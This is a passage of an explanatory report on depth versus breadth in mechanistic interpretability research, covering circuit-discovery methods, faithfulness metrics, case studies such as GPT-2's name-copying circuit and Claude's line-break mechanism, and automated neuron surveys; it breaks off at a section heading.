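# Depth versus breadth in empirical interpretability research

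## What the choice is and how a circuit is found

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks. Developers design the training process, but they don't write the rules a network follows, and its inner workings come without labels. In mechanistic interpretability, the branch this report covers, researchers split a network into pieces, propose a function for each piece, and test the proposal by interfering with that piece while the network runs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) compares this work to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software.

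Finding a circuit is slow work, and there is far more to explain than anyone has time for. Three researchers with six months and one language model could study how it adds, translates, finishes rhymes, refuses requests or does any of thousands of other things. Models also have many parts. The five models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have two to four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but each has between 234 and 1,188 large components and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

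The team could pursue depth by spending all six months on one behaviour, until little about it remained unexplained, or breadth by spending a day on each of a hundred behaviours. The value of either approach depends on how researchers find an explanation and how they check it, so this section describes those steps first.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads followed by an MLP block. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, so the vector at the end of "The keys on the cabinet" can encode that the subject is plural. An MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately, and its individual units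 are called neurons.

Every head and every block reads from the vector, computes something, and adds the result to the vector rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

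Each part of the model adds its output to the same sum, so any part can affect any later part. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as points and the possible connections between them as edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model from 2019 that much of this literature studies. A circuit is a small portion of the graph that is supposed to produce one behaviour.

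### Finding a circuit, step by step

The work begins with a behaviour narrow enough to score. Suppose a model completes "The opposite of hot is" with "cold". The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. If "cold" has a logit of 15 and "short" has a logit of 11, the difference is 4, which makes "cold" about 55 times as probable as "short".

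The logit difference is easier to divide among components than the probability of "cold". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that components add to the running sum, so their contributions to a logit difference roughly add up as well. A component that raises a logit by 2, however, may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Subtracting one logit from another also cancels the parts that favour both words equally. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) likewise recommends the logit difference, partly because it can expose components that work against the right answer. But the logit difference can be misleading, because a change that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement.

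Next the researchers need a second input that resembles the first but calls for a different answer, such as "The opposite of tall is". The original sentence is called the clean input and the altered one is called the corrupted input. On the corrupted input, the model might give "cold" a logit of 10 and "short" a logit of 14, a difference of −4.

This pairing matters because an experiment can reveal only the parts that handle whatever differs between the two sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with landmarks, while pairing it with an Italian translation locates the parts that register the language. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, say that the altered input largely defines the task.

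Good pairs are easy to build for sentences made from a template. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that they are much harder to build for natural text or for behaviour that takes several steps. The behaviours with published circuits are therefore not a random sample of what models do. Sharkey and colleagues call this focus on easy cases "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys where the light is, and they report that attempts to study arbitrary behaviours have been less successful.

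The researchers then use the pair to intervene on the model through activation patching. They run the model on the corrupted input and save its activations, the numbers each component produces. Then they run it on the clean input, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one, and measure how far the logit difference falls. They repeat this for every component, or every edge, and keep those whose effect passes a threshold.

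Ablation is the cruder version, which replaces the value with zero or an average over many inputs. Using zero can disrupt later components, since they may depend on the usual average. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from zeros and switched to averages.

The remaining parts matter, but researchers don't yet know what any of them does. To find each part's role, they look at which words a head reads from and what it writes, form a guess, and design an input that should produce a distinctive result if the guess is right. In the invented example, one head might carry "hot" to the final position, where an MLP block turns it into "cold". Sharkey and colleagues describe this stage as the least formulaic part of the procedure. It relies on intuition and custom experiments, and papers seldom show the failed rounds. It also takes up most of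 the months spent finding a circuit.

### Testing the circuit

The last step is to run the circuit alone. The researchers give the model the clean input but feed corrupted activations through every edge outside the circuit. If the circuit really does the job, the behaviour should survive. Faithfulness expresses how much of it does:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

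In the example, the clean run scored 4 and the corrupted run −4. Suppose the circuit alone scores 2.4. Its faithfulness is then (2.4 + 4) ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.8. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does no better than the corrupted run, and 1 means it matches the full model. This circuit would fall just short of the target set by Hanna and colleagues, who aimed for at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges, or roughly 325 to 650 connections in GPT-2 small.

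A faithfulness score has to come with the circuit's size, because a "circuit" containing the entire model is perfectly faithful and explains nothing. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and compare methods on the whole curve.

A high faithfulness score can mislead because some components push against the right answer. A circuit that leaves them out may match or beat the full model even if it also lacks half of the helpful components. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a study of refusal and flattery in language models, reports scores above 1 as overshoot. The score also depends on how the test is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes in how researchers ablate and measure often changed the score a great deal. A faithfulness of 0.8 therefore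 describes one circuit under one metric and one kind of ablation, and is hard to compare with a 0.8 from another study.

Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient to produce the behaviour by itself. To measure necessity, or how much the behaviour depends on the circuit, researchers corrupt the circuit, leave everything else clean, and divide the drop in score by the same clean-to-corrupted range. If the opposites model scores 0 after its circuit is corrupted, it has lost 4 of the 8 points, and necessity is 0.5.

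A circuit can be 80% sufficient and only 50% necessary, usually because of redundancy. Suppose either of two heads can supply the answer. Ablating one changes nothing because the other still supplies it, so a researcher who ablates heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the answer back, so restoration finds both. If the answer instead needs both heads together, ablation finds each of them, but restoring one at a time finds neither. Heimersheim and Nanda use these two cases to argue that the two directions of patching are not symmetric, and a team that runs only one of them can miss part of a mechanism.

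Wang and colleagues added a stricter requirement, completeness, which says that the circuit and the full model should still behave alike when researchers remove the same parts from both. They could not check every subset of a circuit with 26 attention heads, so they sampled subsets to look for counterexamples.

Removing almost anything from a model does some harm, so the damage from removing a circuit needs a fair comparison. Li and Subramani subtract the damage done by removing a random set of components of the same size and with the same mix of heads and blocks. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, likewise test whether a candidate circuit is more faithful than random circuits. This is a low bar, and they also run far stricter tests, one of which requires the circuit and the full model to be equally likely to outscore each other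 on a random input.

### What the tools have made cheap

Some algorithms automate the search for a circuit's parts. ACDC tests edges one at a time and drops those whose removal has the least effect. EAP-IG estimates the effect of every edge at once using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. It therefore needs only a handful of runs, while full patching needs one per edge. Neither algorithm identifies the roles of the parts it selects, and different methods often select different circuits for the same task.

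Sparse autoencoders change the parts a circuit is made of. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers trained a second network to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a very large set, hoping each feature would have one meaning. The rewriting loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, running on the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, did only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes them as a valuable tool.

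With these tools, a team with six months may now need only days to select circuits for fifty behaviours. But working out what the parts of even one circuit do still requires human analysis, or at least a long series of experiments that somebody has to design.

### Measuring depth and breadth

Depth can be measured by the research time spent on a single phenomenon or by the share of the phenomenon that the explanation accounts for, and the two measures can disagree. Researchers can quantify the second with faithfulness and necessity at a stated circuit size, but these numbers alone overstate how much has been explained. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9 but its components have no assigned roles, we know where the computation happens but not how it works, so researchers should also report the share of components with a tested role.

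Breadth is the number of separate cases a team examines, and that number means little until the reader knows what the cases are. They may be behaviours, inputs for one behaviour (other wordings, rarer words, longer sentences), components, or whole models. A team can also vary the method, or vary the seed (the random starting point of a training run or discovery procedure) to learn whether a result was luck. Testing a thousand prompts from one template gives a thousand cases if inputs are counted, but still covers only one behaviour, component, model, seed and method.

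Two studies from 2026 are broad in different ways. Li and Subramani compared the circuits of different tasks. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied essentially one task, copying a word from earlier in a sequence, and varied how common the words were. They extracted a circuit three times for each of five groups of words in each of five models, which gave them 75 circuits.

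| Axis | Li and Subramani | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | 6 tasks | 1 task, with a smaller check on a second |
| Inputs | 1,000 examples per task | 4 bands of word frequency and a mixed control |
| Components | heads and MLP blocks; separately, neurons | heads and MLP blocks, with their connections |
| Models | 5, from three families, plus training checkpoints of a sixth | 5 sizes from one family |
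| Seeds | one released copy of each model | 3 extractions per model and word group |
| Discovery methods | 2 | 1 |

Both studies are broad, but they measure different things. Li and Subramani used six tasks to measure specificity, which is how much more a task's circuit matters to that task than to others. This cannot be measured with a single task. Bayat Makou and colleagues used three repeated extractions to see how much a circuit changes when the task stays the same.

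### Three questions a team may have

Whether to favour depth or breadth depends on what the team wants to know. To learn how a behaviour works, studying it in one model may be enough, and most of the effort should go into identifying components' roles and testing sufficiency and necessity. Wang and colleagues defend such narrow work by analogy with biology, where researchers have learned about many species by studying a few closely. The analogy holds only if mechanisms recur across models, which further work on the original model cannot establish. Sharkey and colleagues also see value in shared test cases, but warn that a field that relies on toy models and hand-picked subtasks may develop methods that fail in the settings that matter for safety.

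Answering "How common is this?" requires counting cases. A quick test of each case is enough if it classifies the cases correctly. If the test is systematically wrong, a larger sample repeats the error and makes it look better established. A survey therefore needs a few cases studied closely enough to check the quick test against.

A team that plans to act on an explanation, for example to predict when a model will fail or to monitor it in use, needs to know whether the explanation is reliable. For this, the range of inputs tested matters most, along with repeated runs and a second method. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result applies only to the kind of prompts that produced it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a GPT-2 circuit found on sentences with two people in them. Its faithfulness was 0.07 on sentences of that kind,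 which was already poor, and −0.62 on sentences with three people. Even within one kind of sentence, a circuit may match the model well on average but badly on individual examples, according to evidence cited by Sharkey and colleagues. This matters to a team that will apply the explanation to one example at a time.

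## Exhaustive studies of one behaviour

Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small, released in November 2022, is the best-known attempt to explain one behaviour in depth. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called the result "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model".

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

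They picked the task partly because a short procedure solves it: list the names, cross out any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. They wanted to know whether the model does something similar and, if so, which of its parts do it.

They worked backwards from the output using path patching, a refinement of activation patching. Ordinary patching replaces a head's output for every later component, so it mixes the head's direct effect on the answer with effects that pass through other heads. Path patching replaces the output only along a chosen route, such as the one straight to the logits, and holds the other heads at their original values. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice.

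Wang and colleagues found three heads in the last few layers that directly raised the logit of "Mary", which they called name mover heads. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on that name. They also seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. To check this, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended to one name alone, for a thousand cases. That name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

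Four earlier heads direct the name movers to "Mary" instead of "John". Patching the route into the name movers' queries, which determine where those heads attend, led to these four. Called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John), they read from the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John". They pass on which name appeared twice and, as a separate signal, where it first appeared.

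To separate the two signals, the researchers patched in outputs from altered sentences in which one signal was correct and the other was wrong. The results fitted a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal counts as 1 when it is correct and −1 when it points to the other person. When both are correct, the formula predicts 3.30 and the measured value is 3.55. When both are reversed, it predicts −3.30 and the measured value is −3.16. The formula gives position more than twice the weight of identity, so the model mostly avoids whichever name is in a certain position. This could not have been inferred from the three-step procedure.

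The position signal comes from two other groups of heads. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads, with the help of previous token heads, attend to the word after the first "John". Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences by raising the logit of "B" after "A B … A". Here their output had a new use as a pointer to a location.

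| Class of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record at each position which word came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal that "John" has already appeared, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Provide the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
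| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over the copying when the name movers are missing |

### Backup and negative heads

Ten of the 26 heads belong to classes that no one would have designed for the task. For example, two of them, the negative name movers, attend to the correct name but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedges the model's predictions, because training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

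The researchers found the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse, because other heads had started to copy the name. They kept the eight with the largest effects and acknowledged that the cut-off was arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers, and one attends mainly to the wrong name and copies that. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause may be dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so favours networks with spare capacity.

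These heads are a real case of the redundancy that can make a working part look idle when researchers ablate it.

### What the three tests found

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap between the circuit's average logit difference and the full model's, so a smaller gap is better. Their circuit had a gap of 0.46, reaching 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. But a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without any backup or negative heads, had a gap of only 0.1, so faithfulness alone could not show which circuit was the fuller explanation.

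Testing for completeness separated the 26-head circuit from the 13-head circuit, but only partly. When the researchers removed random sets of heads, or one whole class, from both the circuit and the model, the 26-head circuit continued to track the model and the 13-head circuit did not. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing heads that would widen the gap between circuit and model. For the 26-head circuit, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference, and the 13-head circuit did about equally badly. These sets mixed heads from several classes, so the failure revealed little about what the circuit was missing.

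The third test, minimality, checks whether the circuit contains any unnecessary heads. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head's contribution visible. All 26 heads passed, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict an error. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" should also cause mistakes. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

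The explanation's largest omission is what the MLP blocks contribute. The researchers concentrated on attention heads because only heads move information between words, and they left every MLP block running in all the main experiments. The 87% is therefore the score of 26 heads with all the MLP blocks in place. Ablating the first block reversed the model's preference. Ablating any one later block did little, but ablating all the later blocks together brought the logit difference to −1.1. The researchers also skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. Circuits of this sort did poorly in later tests on other kinds of sentence.

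### One head across ordinary text

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied what L10H7, one of the two negative name movers, does on ordinary web text. They found that it lowers the logit of a word that earlier parts of the model predict because the word has already appeared. They call this copy suppression, and it has little to do with names. In "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier parts of the model predict "love". L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

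Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights, which do not depend on any choice of prompts. For 95.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, predicting a token makes the head attend to that same token more than to any other. For 84.7%, attending to a token makes it one of the ten tokens the head suppresses most.

They then measured how much of the head this mechanism explains. They stripped the head down, keeping its attention only to words that the model was already strongly predicting, and keeping only the part of its output that lowers those same words. Next they compared how far two changes moved the model's predictions, using KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities:

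share explained = 1 − (shift with the stripped-down head ÷ shift with the head's direct output averaged away)

The result was 76.9%, meaning that if averaging away the head's output shifts the predictions by 1 unit, the stripped-down version shifts them by 0.231. In the 1% of cases where the head matters most, the result rose to 88.1%. These figures are not comparable with the 87% for the name circuit, because they measure a single head's direct effect on the output over general text, while the 87% measures how well many heads do one narrow task.

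Copy suppression also explains part of the compensation that had surprised Wang and colleagues. When the name movers are removed, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress and the prediction of the right name recovers. The two negative heads account for 39% of the recovery. The backup heads work differently, attending more to a name when the name movers are not already copying it. McDougall and colleagues still found copy suppression, though weaker, in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole cause of this compensation.

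They did not explain exactly when the head acts, how strongly it acts, or why training produces such heads. Still, their study corrects the earlier one. Wang and colleagues accurately described what L10H7 did in their sentences, but gave it too narrow a name because all the sentences were about people's names. Spending more time on the same sentences would probably not have revealed that.

### A week that became months

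*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studies ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each neuron responds to curves at a particular angle, and together the ten cover all angles. The paper is one of the few case studies that report how long the research took. The team expected the work to take a week, but it took months.

The researchers spent much of that time ruling out other explanations. Many of the images that most excite one of the neurons show clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how the neuron had responded to them. Images with clear or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation, by a measure the researchers consider conservative. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and some of the "unrelated" images contained faint curves that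 Cammarata had missed.

The team also drew artificial curves, which raised the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. They then drew angles to test whether the neuron responded to any bent shape, and found that its response grew as the corners became rounder. In a sequel, *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out the neurons' algorithm from the network's weights and built a small network by hand that approximates the real neurons.

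Cammarata and colleagues write that a complete investigation of these ten neurons "would take a book", yet they had "understood the basics of curves at our first glance". It took months of checking to establish that the glance had been right, and curves are unusually easy to recognise, so this is limited evidence that a team could learn the main functions of thousands of neurons by glancing at each one. In those months they also worked out the algorithm, gained confidence that the neurons have no important second function, and developed techniques that work on other neurons.

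Studying the clearest neurons also leaves out the unclear ones. Gorton (2024) re-examined the early layers of InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features.

### How a Claude model breaks lines

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applies this style of work to a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It studies how the model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, such as old emails or court rulings. In one example, lines hold at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the correct prediction is a new line.

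A person looking at a page can easily see whether the next word fits on the line, but a language model receives only token numbers, which don't include the tokens' lengths. It has to learn how many characters each token contains, add them up, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of a word it has not yet produced. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and Haiku adapted to every width by about the third line.

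The account they give has four steps.

1. **Counting.** Several attention heads in the first layer each make a rough estimate. A head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over recent tokens, which indicates how many tokens have gone by. Its weights convert this to characters at about four per token, with a correction for long or short ones. Five such heads together account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads across two layers account for 97%.
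2. **Storing the count.** Ten sparse features cover overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65. The average activations for the 150 possible counts form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. This curve is the "manifold" of the title. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable values would need a huge range of magnitudes, while a curve can hold them all at similar magnitudes.
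3. **Detecting the edge.** Later heads rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. Such a head attends strongly to the previous line break when the line is nearly full. One head's output is almost the same with 5 characters left as with 17, but other heads have different offsets, and their sum removes the ambiguity.
4. **Comparing.** Near the end of the model, the space left and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular directions. A single flat boundary can then separate "fits" from "does not fit". On real text this boundary scored 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

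The researchers tested the account with two interventions. Removing the six-dimensional space that holds the count made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Overwriting the count with the average for a different count changed the model's prediction about whether to break the line.

Their most inventive test was a kind of optical illusion. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to computer code. The researchers inserted "@@" into the prose example without changing the line's length. The heads then attended to it as well as to the line break, which disrupted the prediction of a new line, previously at 79%. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect. The few that severely disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, and the disruption tended to be larger when the string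 drew more of the heads' attention. This is stronger evidence than the repeated-name test on GPT-2, because it would be hard to think of trying "@@" without knowing what the heads do.

Gurnee and colleagues began with patching and probes, which are simple models trained to read a quantity out of the activations. They made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They then used sparse features to find where to look. Dozens of these features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only on artificial text. The researchers describe the geometric analysis as "expensive in researcher time", without giving a figure, and expect it to be hard to apply to concepts less tidy than a count.

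This is among the most detailed accounts of a mechanism in a large model, but it gives no overall figure for how much of the behaviour it explains. Gurnee and colleagues scored the steps separately. They say they did not study how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, how it handles uncertainty or changing widths, or what happens when the next word spans several tokens. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the set-up on openly available models and again found features for position in the line. Automatically generated labels for those features often missed their role in counting, so a quick automated pass may not be an adequate substitute for this kind of work.

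### Training a model to be easier to explain

All of these researchers studied networks as they found them, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to many others. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept during about the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained.

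They then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform the task to a fixed standard. When the sparse and dense models predicted code equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early MLP block, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it selects the matching mark. Each node is a single neuron or a single channel of a head, so this circuit is much smaller than the name circuit, which has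 26 whole heads.

Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and the complete model, with nothing removed, did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made it close a flat list with two brackets.

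#### A stricter ablation

The circuits also had to pass a harder test than the usual patching. Suppose a program creates a variable called "current" as either a set or a piece of text, and the model must later continue the program accordingly. Both versions of the program use the same variable name, so patching from one to the other leaves the name intact. The parts of the model that carry the name therefore keep working even if they are outside the circuit, and the researcher misses them. Gao and colleagues instead froze every node outside the circuit at its average over the whole training text. This removes the name, so the circuit has to include the parts that carry it.

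In early experiments, they found that patching made good scores much easier to get but produced unsatisfying circuits. The comparison also helps in interpreting the 87% for the name circuit, because Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with the same template, which preserve everything those sentences have in common.

Gao and colleagues also ablated the circuits inside the otherwise intact model, and performance on the tasks fell sharply. They do not regard the matter as settled. Their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a still stricter test that swaps in any value the explanation treats as equivalent.

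#### What it costs

Explaining a circuit took roughly one researcher-day, including removing leftover nodes by hand and checking each node's role. This is far less than the months spent on curve detectors, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as dense models of similar ability. At a given size, making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting text. Larger models ease the trade-off, but the researchers have not managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

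The one-day figure also comes from only three circuits, which the researchers chose because they looked simple. Even so, they only partly explained the third, which tracks a variable's type. Multiplying one day by the number of tasks would therefore not give a reliable estimate of the total time needed.

To connect this work to ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other quotation mark. A second example worked less well, and they call these results preliminary.

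### How the cases were chosen

Wang and colleagues wanted a task with a simple solution. Cammarata and colleagues wanted a feature that they could draw artificially and trace back to the input through a few layers. Gurnee and colleagues advise choosing behaviours that the model performs consistently well, since these are likely to have crisper mechanisms. Each choice is sensible for finding a mechanism, but together they produce the bias towards easy cases that Sharkey and colleagues call streetlight interpretability.

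Well-known cases also attract more work. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to indirect objects in GPT-2 small more than three years after the original study. Its stated reasons are that the answer is a single token, the templates are easy to control, the model gets some prompts wrong, and there are earlier findings to compare with. A growing literature can therefore add depth to one case but very little breadth.

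This selection weakens some conclusions more than others. One model with backup heads is enough to refute the assumption that ablation always reveals a component's importance, even if that model is unusual. Path patching and the completeness test are also useful for studying other behaviours. But success on a task chosen for its simplicity is weak evidence that the next task, or even the same task in a larger model, can be explained as well. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, and again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but some of these heads did not attend to the two names.

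## Surveys of many neurons, heads and prompts

A survey avoids most of the bias towards easy cases by taking every component of some kind, or a random sample, and spending very little time on each.

### Every neuron in GPT-2 XL

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. A person spending ten minutes on each neuron would have needed about 25 years of full-time work.

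They automated the checking as well, in a procedure with three steps.

1. **Explaining.** GPT-4 receives passages that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation on each token rescaled to run from 0 to 10. It writes a phrase describing what the neuron responds to.
2. **Simulating.** GPT-4 receives only that phrase and some new passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
3. **Scoring.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

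Suppose the phrase is "words about ships and ports", and one of the new passages contains these five tokens:

| | The | ship | left | the | harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The real values average 4 and the predicted values average 3. If r and p are the distances of each real and predicted value from its average, then

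score = sum of (r × p) ÷ √(sum of r² × sum of p²) = 70 ÷ √(88 × 80) ≈ 0.83

A score of 1 means the two sets of values rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Squaring the score gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, about 70% here.

By the most generous measure, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, meaning that their explanations scored above 0.7 and so accounted for at least half of the variation in their activity. That measure combined the passages that activate a neuron most strongly with random passages. On random passages alone, the share fell to 0.2%. An explanation written from a neuron's strongest activations often fails to predict its activity in ordinary text.

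A low score can mean that the neuron has no short description or that GPT-4 failed to find it. OpenAI reported that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's responses to them. The 1.7% therefore depends on how well GPT-4 explains neurons as well as on the neurons in GPT-2 XL.

More than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI described most of these as not very interesting, and GPT-4 did not correctly explain many of the interesting neurons. The researchers found some of the interesting neurons by looking through the results themselves, including one that responds when an item breaks the pattern of a list. A team that used the scores to choose neurons for closer study would probably have missed the best candidates.

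A high score doesn't prove that the explanation is right, either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to the same explanations. The first checks whether the neuron activates on all text about the stated concept and no other text. The second changes the neuron's activation to see whether the model uses the neuron to handle that concept. Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates on the first test and showed little causal effect on the second.

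The second failure is unsurprising, because GPT-4 was shown what activates a neuron but not how the neuron affects the output. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The explanation "activates on full stops" would score well in both cases.

### Every attention head in GPT-2 small

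GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, so people can inspect them all. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention layer, listed the ten features that depended most on each head, and read examples of text that activated those features.

In a preliminary check of 30 features per layer, *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* reported that the majority, often more than 80%, were interpretable, excluding "dead" features that never activate. But the features belonging to one head often had little in common. Kissane and colleagues estimated that at least 90% of the heads perform several unrelated tasks, which leaves at most 14 heads with a single role.

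They say "at least" because a second role may lie outside the ten features they read. The estimate could also be too high, since it depends on what a reader counts as unrelated. L10H7, the copy suppression head, lowers the logit of whatever repeated word the model is already predicting. Someone who noted only the words involved could list dozens of topics for that head and miss the one operation behind them. The features also depend on the training run, since autoencoders trained from different seeds find partly different ones.

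The survey did help explain why GPT-2 small has several induction heads, which continue repeated sequences and had seemed redundant. Their features suggested that some specialise in long repeated sequences and others in short ones. Kissane and colleagues then tested this more rigorously and confirmed it. Without the survey, they would have had little reason to compare those heads by repetition length.

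### The 2026 audits of neurons

By 2024 many researchers had switched from studying single neurons to studying the features of sparse autoencoders. Several audits in late 2026 challenged that decision. In October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern language models are understandable. He had started the GPT-2 XL project at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

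The essay counts poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, instead of neurons. A neuron adds a fixed output vector, multiplied by its activation, to the running sum. An activation of 3 adds three times the vector, while −3 subtracts the same amount and pushes the logits the opposite way. In GPT-2 the activation is almost never far below zero. Newer models such as Qwen3 compute it as a product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two poles can respond to quite different text.

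In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimated that:

- roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots
- about 7% have two related jobs
- 2–4% are not yet understood

Counting by pole makes the result look somewhat cleaner than counting by neuron would. A neuron with one job at its positive pole and an unrelated job at its negative pole counts as two successes. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, up to 20% of neurons could have at least one such pole.

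#### How the thresholds move the figures

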